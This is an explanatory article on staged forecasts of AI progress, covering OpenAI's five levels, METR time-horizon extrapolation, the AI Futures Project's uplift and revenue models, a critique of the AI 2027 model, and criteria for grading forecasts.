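# Staged AI forecasts against events: predictions of agents by 2026 and self-improving systems by 2030

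## What a staged forecast of AI progress claims

A staged forecast of AI progress gives dates for a sequence of milestones, each usually a condition for the next. The sequence usually starts with an assistant, which answers questions and drafts text on request. The next milestone is an agent, which uses tools to carry out tasks of many steps with little human direction. The later milestones are a system that can do all of a company's programming, then one that can do AI research, and finally superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. A forecast of useful agents by 2026 and self-improving systems by 2030 gives dates for two points in this sequence.

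Company heads, researchers, forecasting groups and survey respondents have all made predictions of this kind. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published a well-known example, the scenario AI 2027. One of the scenario's contributors summarized the sequence in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*: agents improve gradually through 2025 and 2026, coding agents speed up AI research in 2027, and superintelligence follows by early 2028.

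### OpenAI's five levels

In July 2024, Bloomberg's *OpenAI scale ranks progress toward ‘human-level’ problem solving* reported that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had presented its own five-level scale to its staff. Bloomberg also reproduced an internal document, whose short definitions appear in Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024). These do not quite match Bloomberg's fuller descriptions.

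| Level | Short definition (Axios) | Fuller description (Bloomberg) |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Chatbots | Converses in ordinary language | The same |
| 2. Reasoners | Solves problems at human level | Solves basic problems as well as a person with a doctorate who has no tools to hand |
| 3. Agents | Can take actions | Can spend several days taking actions for a user |
| 4. Innovators | Can aid in invention | Can come up with new innovations |
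| 5. Organizations | Can do the work of an organization | The same |

The differences are large enough to move a date by years. A program that books a restaurant table takes actions, but very few programs could work on a project unsupervised for several days. Statistical software has aided invention for decades but has not invented anything itself. OpenAI's leaders called the scheme a work in progress, placed the company at level 1 and thought it was close to level 2. They attached no dates to the levels, so the scheme gives only their order.

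OpenAI's scale also does not specify where artificial general intelligence (AGI) begins. OpenAI defines AGI as an autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work, but Goldman (2024) pointed out in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress* that neither AGI nor superintelligence appears among the five levels. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called AGI a sloppy term in January 2025 and, according to Enlightened Spectator, said one could find people who would call each of the levels AGI. Researchers at Google DeepMind had proposed a different scale in 2023, with levels running from "emerging" through "competent", "expert" and "virtuoso" to "superhuman". It ranks systems by how well they perform compared with people, while OpenAI's mostly ranks them by the kind of work they do.

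Forecasters who care about AI research need finer steps between agents and superintelligence, and the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) defines the most explicit ones. Its Automated Coder can replace the entire coding staff of a leading AI company. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) restates this milestone as the point when the company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. The Superhuman AI Researcher also matches the best human researcher in "research taste", the skill of choosing directions and experiments and learning from the results, and so makes human researchers unnecessary. Superintelligence arrives when, at virtually all cognitive tasks, the gap between AI and the best humans is twice the gap between the best humans and the median professional. These definitions are much more precise than OpenAI's, but the test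 for an Automated Coder remains hypothetical because no company is likely to dismiss its engineers to run it.

### Order, date and cause

Any staged forecast contains three claims, which are easy to accept or reject together. The first is that the steps will come in a particular order, for example that AI will master programming before it masters the judgment of a good researcher. The second is that each step will come at a particular date. The third is that reaching one step causes the next to come sooner.

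These claims can fail separately. Every milestone might arrive in the expected order but ten years late. Or automated coding might arrive on time but barely change the pace of research, because researchers were mostly waiting for something other than code.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, by Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), lists among its working assumptions that powerful AI systems could plausibly arrive by 2030. A separate assumption, based on economic growth models, is that it is plausible that AI which automates research will lead to more and better AI, which automates more research, in a runaway loop. "Plausible" is not a probability estimate in either case, and a reader can accept one assumption without the other.

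Such a loop is called recursive self-improvement. AI systems improve how their successors are built, and those successors then do the same more effectively. No program has to rewrite itself while it runs. A single gain in speed is not enough, because if AI tools made every researcher 20% faster and the gain stayed there, progress would be faster but would not keep accelerating. Forecasters call the period from automated coding or research to superintelligence the takeoff, and its length depends heavily on the strength of this loop.

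In the AI Futures Project's account, the link works through experiments. Automated coding lets a company set up experiments faster, but the company has a limited number of chips to run them on, so extra coding ability helps less and less. Better research taste gets more out of each experiment, but new ideas become harder to find as the easy ones are used up. In the December 2025 version, with the middle estimates of Eli Lifland, one of the group's forecasters, each doubling of the research speed-up took 20% longer than the one before, so improvements in taste alone did not produce an accelerating loop. Successive doublings got faster in 38% of the simulations. Forecasters can therefore expect all the steps in this order and still doubt the strongest form of the causal claim.

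### Forecasts, scenarios, goals and remarks

When a predicted date passes, an author's obligation to readers depends on the kind of statement they made. A probability forecast commits its author to a number. When Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, wrote in December 2025 that he saw a 6% chance of no AGI even in 2050, he accepted that this could happen without meaning he had been foolish. A single outcome rarely settles whether such a number was good, but a long run of forecasts can, because about 6 in 100 of the things a forecaster calls 6% likely should happen.

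A scenario forecasts events as a story with dates. In the podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP, 2026), Lifland, a co-author of AI 2027, said that he and his co-authors tried to make the most important points the most likely ones, then filled in many details that they knew were individually unlikely. Each added detail makes the whole story less likely to come true. Even ten independent details that are each 80% likely have only about an 11% chance of all coming true. A scenario therefore commits its authors to the main line of events and much less to the particulars, and judging it fairly requires asking them which is which.

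Some scenarios commit their authors to even less. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), written for the research organization RAND, compares them to the contingencies that military planners use to prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing how probable it is. A scenario written for that purpose has to be possible and serious, but it doesn't have to be the most likely future.

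Companies also publish goals. According to the news report *Sam Altman says OpenAI will have a ‘legitimate AI researcher’ by 2028*, Altman said OpenAI was on track for an intern-level AI research assistant by September 2026 and a fully automated AI researcher by 2028. A goal commits the company to try, but it is weaker evidence about the future than it sounds, because the company wants the result, controls part of the effort and usually decides whether it has succeeded.

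The last kind of forecast is the loose remark. Altman wrote in January 2025, as Fortune (2025) reported, that the year might see the first AI agents "join the workforce". Because he wrote "might", no outcome could refute him, and he did not say what joining the workforce involves. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was just as guarded after the company launched its GPT-6 Astra model in September 2026, saying that future observers may look back on it as the arrival of AGI. The launch materials made no such formal claim, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*. People widely repeat remarks like these as predictions, usually leaving out the "might" or "may".

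### Which date, and on what condition

A careful forecaster can seem to give two dates for one event, a median and a mode. The median is the date by which the forecaster thinks the event is 50% likely to have happened, and the mode is the single most likely date. Suppose someone gives 20% to 2027, 15% each to 2028 and 2029, and spreads the other 50% thinly over later decades and "never". The modal year is 2027, but the median is the end of 2029.

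Forecasts of AI milestones are often lopsided, because a milestone cannot arrive before the forecast is made but can arrive much later. In December 2025, Lifland's median forecast for the Automated Coder was mid-2032. He gave it a 10% chance of arriving by mid-2027, five years before the median, and a 10% chance of arriving after 2085, more than fifty years after the median.

AI 2027 was built around Kokotajlo's modal forecast for AGI, the single year he thought most likely. That year was still 2027 at publication, though his median had already slipped to 2028. The contributor writing in Astral Codex Ten suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast" case, meaning one faster than about four in five possible futures. Several newspapers later compared the old modal year with a newer figure of a different kind and reported the difference as a change of mind. *Clarifying how our AI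 timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) gives the like-for-like comparison, in which Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved from 2028 to December 2030.

A forecast date can also depend on a condition. In its August 2026 update, the AI Futures Project (2026) stated that its forecasts assume AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government stepping in to slow it. The group conceded that it had been unclear about this before, and that some of its forecasters had made a different assumption from the one its documents implied. Stating the condition makes a forecast easier to interpret, because otherwise a median of 2032 could reflect a belief that the engineering is hard or a belief that governments will intervene, and those call for quite different preparations. But if someone deliberately slows development, a missed date no longer counts plainly against the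 forecaster, and a judge has to estimate what would have happened otherwise.

### The measures

Forecasters track progress between milestones using a few measured quantities. The best known is the time horizon, from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR gives models tasks that people have also done. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) explains that METR measures a task's difficulty by how long people took to do it. A curve of success rate against task length then shows the length at which a model succeeds 50% or 80% of the time. A 50% horizon of two hours means that the model completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours, though the model itself may finish in minutes. The doubling time is how long a growing quantity takes to double, so a horizon with a doubling time of four months grows eightfold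 in a year.

The critic Ramez Naam objects in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that such tests favor tasks that a machine can grade, and so leave out much of the messiness of real work. His objection is about what the number means for an actual job, and it applies to nearly every benchmark (a standard test for AI).

Uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up a kind of work, so a coding uplift of 2x means programming goes twice as fast. If programming takes 40 of a project's 100 hours, doubling its speed saves 20 hours, so the whole project goes only 1.25 times as fast. Even instant programming would leave 60 hours of other work, for an overall uplift of about 1.7x. Confusing coding uplift with research uplift is perhaps the easiest way to overstate the causal claim in a staged forecast.

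The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one score per model, which makes it easy to compare models and see whether progress has sped up. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project estimated the current level at 161 and the growth at 15 points a year. But points on this scale don't translate into hours or jobs, so a forecaster has to guess what score an Automated Coder would reach before using the index to predict that milestone.

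### Weak and strong readings

"Agents by 2026" and "self-improving systems by 2030" can each mean that some such systems exist or that they do most of the work. The dates are also ambiguous, since "by 2026" may mean before the year begins or before it ends. The table uses the later deadline, which is more generous to the forecast.

| Prediction | Weak reading: some exist | Strong reading: they do most of the work |
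|---|---|---|
| Agents by 2026 | By the end of 2026, some AI systems in real use complete useful tasks of many steps with tools and little human direction. | By the end of 2026, agents do most of the work in computer-based occupations, while people mainly set tasks and check results. |
| Self-improving systems by 2030 | By the end of 2030, some AI systems do part of the work of making their successors and measurably speed it up. | By the end of 2030, AI systems do most of that work, including the choice of what to try, and each generation speeds up the making of the next. |

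The strong reading of self-improvement is full recursive self-improvement, while the weak reading requires no runaway loop. There is some basis for using "most" as a threshold, since Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners should revise any assumption of slow progress once AI systems have substantially automated more than 50% of AI research. But it has to be clear what the 50% measures, because an AI system might write most of a laboratory's code while people made nearly all the decisions about which code was worth writing.

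The strong reading also depends on adoption. Sarma and colleagues separate what AI can do, whether organizations deploy it, and how far society changes as a result. An agent that can do most of an accountant's work satisfies the strong reading only when employers give it that work, which purchasing, regulation and habit may delay for years.

OpenAI's research goal shows how easily the same date can be given either reading. Altman's goal of a "fully automated" researcher by 2028 is close to the strong reading. TechRadar describes the same goal as AI systems conducting a significant portion of OpenAI's research by March 2028, alongside its human researchers. A company could achieve that while people still did most of the work.

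## How the dates are derived

Most dates for automated coding come from simple arithmetic. A forecaster chooses an indicator that has grown steadily, estimates its growth rate, decides what level would amount to the milestone, and calculates when the trend will reach it. The forecaster then adjusts for AI speeding up the research that produces better AI. Forecasters rarely dispute the arithmetic, but they do dispute the inputs, and some of the most important inputs are guesses. The time horizon is a good example because METR publishes its method in detail.

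### How METR fits a time horizon

METR runs each model on more than a hundred software tasks, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, and reads the horizon off the fitted curve of success rate against task length. The curve has two parameters for each model. One, h, is the 50% horizon. The other, β, describes how steeply success falls off around it. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the horizon at any success rate p:

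`horizon at p = h · (1/p − 1)^(1/β)`

At p = 50% the bracket equals 1, so the horizon is h. At 80% the bracket equals 1/4, so the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon if β is 1 and a sixteenth if β is 0.5. A model with a 50% horizon of 320 minutes would have an 80% horizon of 80 minutes in the first case and 20 minutes in the second, so a headline about "the length of task AI can do" means little without the success rate.

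METR estimates the uncertainty by repeatedly drawing random samples from its data and refitting the curve to each one. It samples families of similar tasks first, then tasks within each family, then attempts at each task. Sampling whole families matters because ten variations on one problem are weaker evidence than ten unrelated problems. Resampling doesn't correct mistakes in the fitting itself. Until March 2026, the software used a penalized regression, which pulls estimates away from the values that best fit the data. Correcting this lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

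METR then plots the horizons on a logarithmic scale against the models' release dates, so steady doubling appears as a straight line. The slope gives the doubling time, which depends on the tasks and years included in the fit. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports a doubling time of 131 days since 2023 on its enlarged set of tasks, compared with 165 days on the old set. The two fits use mostly the same models, and the new points fit a line slightly less well. Starting the fit in 2024 instead of 2023 shortens METR's estimate to 89 days.

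Horizons grew more slowly over the longer record. Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that they had doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 through 2025. At that pace, the leading 50% horizon would be somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026. A month after making her forecasts for the year, she thought those for software engineering were much too conservative.

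### Solving for the date

Suppose the horizon is `H0` at time `t0` and doubles every `D` days. It reaches a threshold `H*` at

`t* = t0 + D · log2(H*/H0)`

The logarithm counts the doublings still needed. The starting point here is Claude Opus 4.5, a model Anthropic released in November 2025. *METR have released Time Horizons 1.1* gives its 50% horizon as 4 hours 49 minutes on METR's old tasks and 5 hours 20 minutes (320 minutes) on the new ones.

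A work-month is about 167 hours, or 10,020 minutes. That is 31 times the starting horizon, so reaching it takes 4.97 doublings. A work-year of 2,000 hours is 375 times the starting horizon and takes 8.55 doublings. The table gives the resulting dates for three doubling times: 89 days (the fit since 2024), 122 days (the four months that Newsroom America quotes), and 207 days (close to the pace that Cotra described for 2019 to 2025).

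| Doubling time | Work-month (167 hours) | Work-year (2,000 hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | February 2027 | December 2027 |
| 122 days | July 2027 | October 2028 |
| 207 days | September 2028 | September 2030 |

The threshold, which nobody has measured, affects the dates about as much as the trend, which METR can measure. The middle row gives a work-month date of July 2027, based on a doubling time of 122 days. Slowing the doubling time to 207 days delays that date by 14 months, and so does keeping the 122 days but requiring a work-year instead of a work-month.

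The starting horizon matters much less. Using the new measurement of Opus 4.5 instead of the old one brings every date in the middle row forward by only 18 days, and a 20% error in the starting horizon moves them by less than six weeks. The difference between a 12-hour and a 15-hour horizon for a new model usually shifts the dates by about a month.

The date also depends on the success rate required. Under METR's formula, requiring 80% success instead of 50% adds 2/β doublings, if β stays the same across models. With a doubling time of 122 days, the 50% horizon reaches one work-month in July 2027. The 80% horizon reaches it in March 2028 if β is 1 and in November 2028 if β is 0.5.

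One can argue that an AI would need a horizon of a work-month to let a company do without its programmers, since people divide longer projects into pieces of about that size. One can also argue for several years, since someone still has to decide on the pieces and fit them together. Naam objects to benchmark tasks, arguing that METR's horizon greatly overstates the length of real research tasks that an AI can complete, which is a reason to require a longer horizon. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, went further and doubted whether any finite horizon corresponds to the Automated Coder.

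Some forecasters treat the threshold as an intermediate step toward full automation of AI research. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) judged it unlikely that AI would reach an 80% horizon of one month by the start of 2028, and unlikely that full automation would follow in the time left even if it did. Most routes to full automation before 2028 therefore seemed to need a breakthrough that broke the trend. The faster growth that METR has measured since then weakens the first judgment, because an 89-day doubling time and a β of 1 would bring the 80% work-month in August 2027. It does not affect the second, which is about how much work remains after the threshold.

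These thresholds also lay far beyond the tasks METR had timed people doing. Paying experts to spend a month on each of dozens of tasks is slow and expensive. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November 2026, adding tasks that Newsroom America describes as estimated to take people far longer than the originals. For the longest tasks, then, the human time on one axis of the plot is also partly an estimate.

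### When each doubling comes sooner than the last

The table assumes that the doubling time stays constant. If it shrinks, growth is superexponential, and the results change surprisingly fast.

Suppose each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes time D, the second takes 0.9D, the third 0.81D, and so on. These times form a geometric series with sum D/(1 − 0.9), or 10D, so an unlimited number of doublings fits within ten times the length of the first. The first n doublings take 10D(1 − 0.9^n).

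If the first doubling takes 122 days and later ones are shorter, the horizon reaches one work-month in April 2027 instead of July 2027, one work-year in November 2027 instead of October 2028, and ten work-years in April 2028 instead of November 2029. It passes every finite length by about March 2029. The choice of threshold affects the date much less than before because the later doublings take very little time.

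The date depends heavily on how quickly the doubling time shrinks. If each doubling takes 5% less time than the last, the limit is 20D, and the horizon passes every finite length in July 2032 instead of March 2029. These cases are hard to distinguish using past data. Doubling times have been shorter since 2024 than over the whole record, as superexponential growth would predict, but a single speed-up around 2024 followed by steady growth would look much the same.

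Forecasters have two separate reasons to expect doubling times to shrink. The first is that an AI able to do any task a person can, however long, would have no finite horizon, so if such an AI ever arrives, the horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially. This argument is sound, but it doesn't establish that the faster growth has begun or that doubling times shrink by a steady 10%.

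The second reason is AI's contribution to AI research. The AI Futures Model handles the two reasons separately using "effective compute", the computing power used in training, adjusted upward for better algorithms. One part of the model relates effective compute to capability, and this relation can be superexponential. Another part projects how fast effective compute will grow, including the effect of AI-assisted research. Lifland and colleagues noted in August 2026 that people disagree strongly about how effective compute relates to capability, and that this disagreement can lead to vastly different dates.

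Some of the recent growth in horizons may already come from researchers using AI, but until August 2026 the AI Futures Project calibrated its model as though current progress matched what people would have achieved without AI. This understated how much growth in effective compute lay behind the recent progress in horizons. The simulation then added AI's help on top, counting it twice and producing dates that were too early. The August version corrects this. It also accounts for the need to train a model with a better algorithm before the algorithm improves a company's AI, which makes the very fastest takeoffs less likely.

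### Earlier forecasts from computing power

Forecasters were doing this kind of calculation years before METR measured its first horizon. In 2020 Cotra, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, tried to estimate when someone could afford to train "transformative" AI, meaning AI with effects on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. Her indicator was the number of arithmetic operations used in training.

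Nobody knew how many operations such a system would need, so Cotra took her thresholds from biology, a method now called "biological anchors". One anchor was the computation a human brain performs between birth and adulthood, about 10^24 operations. Another was the computation performed by all nervous systems over the course of evolution, about 10^41 operations. For several anchors between these two, Cotra assumed a neural network that takes about as much computation to run as the brain, and estimated how much training a network of that size would need. She then weighted the anchors and combined them.

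The highest of these figures is 10^17 times the lowest, a gap of about 56 doublings. That is more than fifteen times the number of doublings between a work-month and a work-year, so the choice of weights largely determined the answer.

The growth side of the calculation had three parts: how much developers would spend on their largest training runs, how fast the price of computation would fall, and how fast better algorithms would reduce the computation needed. Cotra's median date was about 2050, and in 2022 she moved it to about 2040.

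Retrospectives, including one in Astral Codex Ten in 2026, found that Cotra was about right on spending and hardware prices but badly wrong on algorithms. She had assumed that algorithmic progress would halve the required computation every two to three years. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI estimated that the halving time for language models had been about eight months, with a plausible range of five to fourteen. Over ten years, halving every eight months reduces the required computation about 33,000-fold, compared with 16-fold for halving every two and a half years.

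So the error was in the estimate of algorithmic progress, the hardest of the three growth rates to observe. Chip prices are public, and company accounts contain some evidence of training costs, but researchers have to infer algorithmic progress from how well different models perform for the computing power they used. The retrospectives could not settle whether any of the biological thresholds was right, because the AI needed to test them does not exist yet.

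Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, added the research feedback in 2023. His model had one threshold for AI that could do 20% of all cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, and a much higher one for AI that could do all of them. Between the two, AI does a growing share of the work of designing chips and algorithms, so effective compute grows faster and AI masters the remaining tasks sooner than the original trend implied. Davidson defined takeoff as the time between the two thresholds, with a median estimate of about three years.

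This improved on a fixed trend, but it required two more numbers that nobody had measured: how far apart the thresholds are, and how much extra progress comes from extra research effort. The AI Futures Model kept the same general structure and much of the same uncertainty.

### titotal's critique and the rebuilt model

AI 2027 came with its own timelines model, which used two methods. The first extrapolated METR's time horizon, and in its superexponential version each doubling took 10% less time than the last. The second estimated when AI would reach the ceiling of a benchmark of research engineering tasks, and then how long it would take to close the remaining gaps to a "superhuman coder", a milestone slightly stronger than the Automated Coder.

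In June 2025 a physicist who writes under the name titotal published a long critique of this model, aimed mainly at the superexponential curve. As titotal pointed out, the measured horizon hardly affects the forecast, because the curve reaches infinity within a fixed time. The geometric series confirms this. With a first doubling of 122 days, lowering the starting horizon from 320 minutes to about five would delay the work-year by about two years under steady doubling, but by less than eight months under the shrinking schedule. The forecast therefore depends mostly on the assumed shape of the curve and only weakly on the model's main piece of evidence.

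titotal also extended the curve backward and found that it fitted METR's historical data poorly. The model's allowance for AI speeding up research had a similar problem when titotal ran it backward, because it implied past speed-ups that did not match what the authors themselves believed. In the second method, much of the result depended on gap lengths that the authors had estimated by judgment. Finally, a graph that the authors had shared publicly to illustrate the superexponential trend did not come from the model's actual curve. titotal concluded that the model's complexity gave it an air of rigor that the data could not support.

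Replying for the authors, Lifland accepted several of the points, including the one about past speed-ups, and the group revised the model. He defended superexponential growth by arguing that an AI able to match people at everything has no finite horizon. He also defended building such models, on the grounds that people have to plan around some date and a forecast with explicit assumptions is easier to criticize than a hunch.

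In the AI Futures Project's August 2026 update, Lifland recalled that the old model gave a median of December 2028 for the superhuman coder, but his own median was 2030 because he expected the model to contain mistakes he had not found. By the time of the update, he thought 2030 looked closer to right. This reflects well on his judgment, but it also supports titotal's view that the model deserved less trust than its detail suggested.

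In December 2025 the group released the AI Futures Model, which predicted full coding automation three to five years later than its previous model had. Most of the change came from the group expecting AI to speed up research less before coding is fully automated. The earlier estimate of this speedup was one of the points titotal had criticized, and a horizon measured on benchmark tasks provides almost no information about it.

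Three months later, in its April 2026 update, the AI Futures Project moved its dates back toward the present. It switched to METR's new task set and added three new models. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered his threshold for the Automated Coder from an 80% horizon of three years to one year, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. His median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved by a similar amount, to mid-2030.

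The lower threshold alone removes 1.58 doublings from Kokotajlo's forecast. At his old and new doubling times, that brings the forecast forward by six to nine months, a third to a half of the total change. So a considerable part of his apparent response to new measurements came from a change in his view of how well an AI has to perform on them. That view may well be right, since using a model every day can reveal things that a benchmark misses. But checking only whether METR's trend had sped up would not have revealed the change.

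### The uplift method

By August 2026 the group wanted an indicator with a clearer finish line, and chose coding uplift. Lifland and colleagues first presented a simple version with three inputs. It tracks uplift minus 1, because an uplift of 1x means no help at all, and only the part above 1 can double from a small beginning. The formula has the same form as the one for horizons:

`t* = t0 + D · log2((U* − 1)/(U0 − 1))`

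Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift `U0` of 2x, a doubling time `D` of 5 months, and a threshold `U*` of 20x for the Automated Coder. Uplift minus 1 must therefore rise from 1 to 19. This takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, so counting from August 2026 gives a date of May 2028.

The table shows how far the date moves when the inputs change. The first row uses Kokotajlo's medians, and the others use alternative figures from the same update.

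| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling time of (uplift − 1) | Threshold | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 5 months | 20x | May 2028 |
| 2x | 5 months | 32x | September 2028 |
| 1.04x | 5 months | 20x | April 2030 |
| 4x | 3.5 months | 20x | May 2027 |

The 32x threshold is the full AI Futures Model's median figure, and it makes only four months' difference to the date. The method's great advantage over time horizons is that its threshold is easier to estimate. Someone who doesn't know whether an Automated Coder needs a time horizon of a month or a decade can still say with some confidence that it would speed up coding by tens of times.

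The weak point is now the starting level, which hardly mattered before. Kokotajlo took 1.04x as a rough lower bound from a METR study that found uplifts between 1.04x and 1.2x, which METR itself thought were biased downward. The high figure, an average of 4x, comes from an April 2026 survey of Anthropic staff. The two figures produce dates almost three years apart when the higher one is paired with the faster growth rate.

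The growth rate estimate also relies on reports from Anthropic's staff. The uplift they reported rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, so uplift minus 1 rose twelvefold, doubling about every two months. The group lengthened this doubling time to about 3.5 months because the later survey concerned Claude Mythos Preview, which was ahead of Anthropic's long-term trend in capability. Kokotajlo then chose 5 months, partly in deference to other researchers who felt growth was slower.

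He made the fair point that a constant bias among the staff would not affect the doubling time. If employees always report twice the true gain, the reported gain still doubles in the same time as the true gain. But the 1.25x was a median among people selected for heavy use of Anthropic's coding tool, while the 4x was a geometric mean from a later survey. Some of the apparent growth may therefore come from the change in survey method.

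The full model replaces the constant doubling time with an S-shaped curve for the share of coding tasks that AI can do. Uplift grows much like steady doubling until the milestone is close, then grows faster. The full model also accounts for changes in computing power, the number of human researchers, and AI's own contribution to research.

### Revenue, and the agreement of three methods

The AI Futures Project's third indicator was the annual revenue of the leading AI developer. The idea is that customers pay more for AI that can do more, so revenue roughly measures usefulness in a way that no benchmark designer controls. Revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the group extended that relation to the revenue at which it guessed an Automated Coder would exist.

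The forecasters expected the relation to change. Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold a year for several years, but they used median growth rates of five- to sevenfold because they expected growth to slow soon. If the milestone required a hundred times the current revenue, tenfold annual growth would reach it in 24 months and sixfold growth in about 31. Revenue also depends on factors largely unrelated to capability, such as how much of its computing power a company uses to serve customers and how much profit it makes on that service.

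Of the three methods, time horizon is the easiest to measure. Revenue is available without asking anyone's opinion, but it measures coding ability only indirectly. Uplift has the clearest threshold, and its growth appears closer to a steady exponential in effective compute, so the group gave it the most weight in its combined forecast.

All three gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo found striking. He said he had guessed the inputs without working out the results, and took the agreement as some reason for more confidence. The agreement does add some support, because if revenue had pointed to 2027 and uplift to 2045, at least one of them would have needed an explanation.

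But the three methods are not fully independent. They use the same model, with the same projections of computing power and the same account of how AI speeds up research, so a mistake in any of these would move all three dates together. Anthropic's growth also affects both the revenue and the uplift figures, and much of what it sells is coding help. Above all, the same people set all the thresholds. The group acknowledged that it might have chosen inputs that confirmed its existing views, and Lifland had seen the simple uplift model's results before he set his uplift inputs.

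The three forecasters each adjusted the model's result for whatever they thought it left out. Kokotajlo's final median for the Automated Coder was November 2027, Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030. These medians span more than two years even though all three had the same model and data, whereas Kokotajlo's three methods roughly agreed with one another. This suggests that the date depends more on the forecaster than on the method.

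The adjustments were mostly judgments about factors a model cannot include. Halstead's version of the model gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030, which he reduced to 60% because it felt too confident. Lifland moved his forecast later to allow for unknown errors and the possibility that a shortage of suitable training data would slow progress. Kokotajlo stayed close to the model but moved his date one month earlier to account for how closely events had followed AI 2027.

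A forecaster can also derive dates by comparing progress so far with a dated scenario and stretching the rest of the scenario accordingly. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that progress had run at about 0.65 times the pace of the AI 2027 scenario. AI 2027 had placed the takeoff in 2027, between 21 and 33 months after its publication in April 2025. Dividing those intervals by 0.65 gives 32 and 51 months, so the takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The forecaster doesn't have to choose a threshold because the scenario already contains one, but this also means the calculation can't show whether the later part of the scenario is plausible. Lifland and Kokotajlo also expected computing power and research staff to grow more slowly in the later years, which would make the stretched dates too early unless AI's own contribution made up the difference.

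Outsiders have checked little of this. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of independent validation as one of the main weaknesses of AI forecasting. They recommend that people outside the forecasting groups challenge the core assumptions, publish how much the results change with each input, and compare the models' predictions with what happens. titotal did much of the first two for the AI 2027 model, unpaid and after the model was published.

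The August 2026 version was soon compared with events. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred from a METR report in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI progress was already 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate. Even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the three, that had less than a 4% chance.

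## How to grade a staged forecast, including the parts not yet due

In November 2026 the AI Futures Project could tell how unlikely events had been under its August model, because the model gave a probability for each speed of AI progress. Most predictions about AI include much less of the information a grader needs. A fair grade requires the original wording and its date, a definition that two judges would apply the same way, a deadline, a probability, a judge other than the author, and a baseline that shows how hard the prediction was.

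### What a fair grade needs

Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI" shows how much a grader has to add when some of these are missing. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, written in late 2025, found that the prediction's strength varied between statements. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in an October 2024 essay that such AI "could come as early as 2026" but might take much longer. The company's March 2025 submission to the White House said it could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027. An Anthropic blog post about the submission then said the company expected it in late 2026 or early 2027, and credited that claim to the essay. A grader who used only the blog post would hold Amodei to a stronger claim than he made in his essay.

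The prediction also needed a more precise definition. Amodei had described AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Redwood Research translated this into three abilities: doing virtually all AI research without human help, doing virtually all the remote research work of any one company in most scientific fields, and doing the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely. The prediction would be clearly false if AI obviously had none of these abilities by the start of July 2027, a generous reading of "early 2027". The analyst who wrote this definition thought the prediction only about 6% likely to come true, and asked readers to correct any misreading. But a skeptic has some reason to prefer a demanding definition, so someone with no stake in the result should approve it.

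Older forecasts show how vague wording makes grading harder. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* includes a 1977 forecast that American cars would average 27 to 29 miles per gallon in 2000, which is easy to check. It also includes a 1964 forecast that a central data store "with wide access" would be operating between 1971 and 1991. The growth of the internet made this true in different decades, depending on whether wide access means thousands, millions or billions of people. If every reasonable reading of a vague forecast gives the same result, the judge can report that result. If the results differ, the judge should report one for each reading.

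The forecast should also name the source that will settle it. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) does this for each of its questions. For example, a question about British economic growth resolves from a particular release by the Office for National Statistics. If a forecast doesn't name its source, the right figure may not exist when the deadline comes. Open Philanthropy describes a 1967 forecast of the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000, for which one of the two available sources counted only people aged 15 and over. This problem is more likely with AI forecasts, because a company can keep its most capable system private.

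Anthropic also did not give a probability. Some of its statements suggested a probability above 50% and others perhaps 25%, so Redwood Research assumed about 50%. This assumption greatly affects the grade, because a miss that would be serious at 95% is unremarkable at 50%.

Finally, a forecaster can be right almost every time by predicting only easy things, for example that the world will have more than five billion people in ten years. Comparing forecasts with a baseline guards against this. The simplest baseline, "no change", is too easy to beat in AI because benchmark scores nearly always rise, so extending the existing trend is a better test. In October 2025 Redwood Research extended METR's trend and got a 50% time horizon of about 16 hours for the end of 2026. A forecaster who gave the same figure would deserve credit only for trusting the trend.

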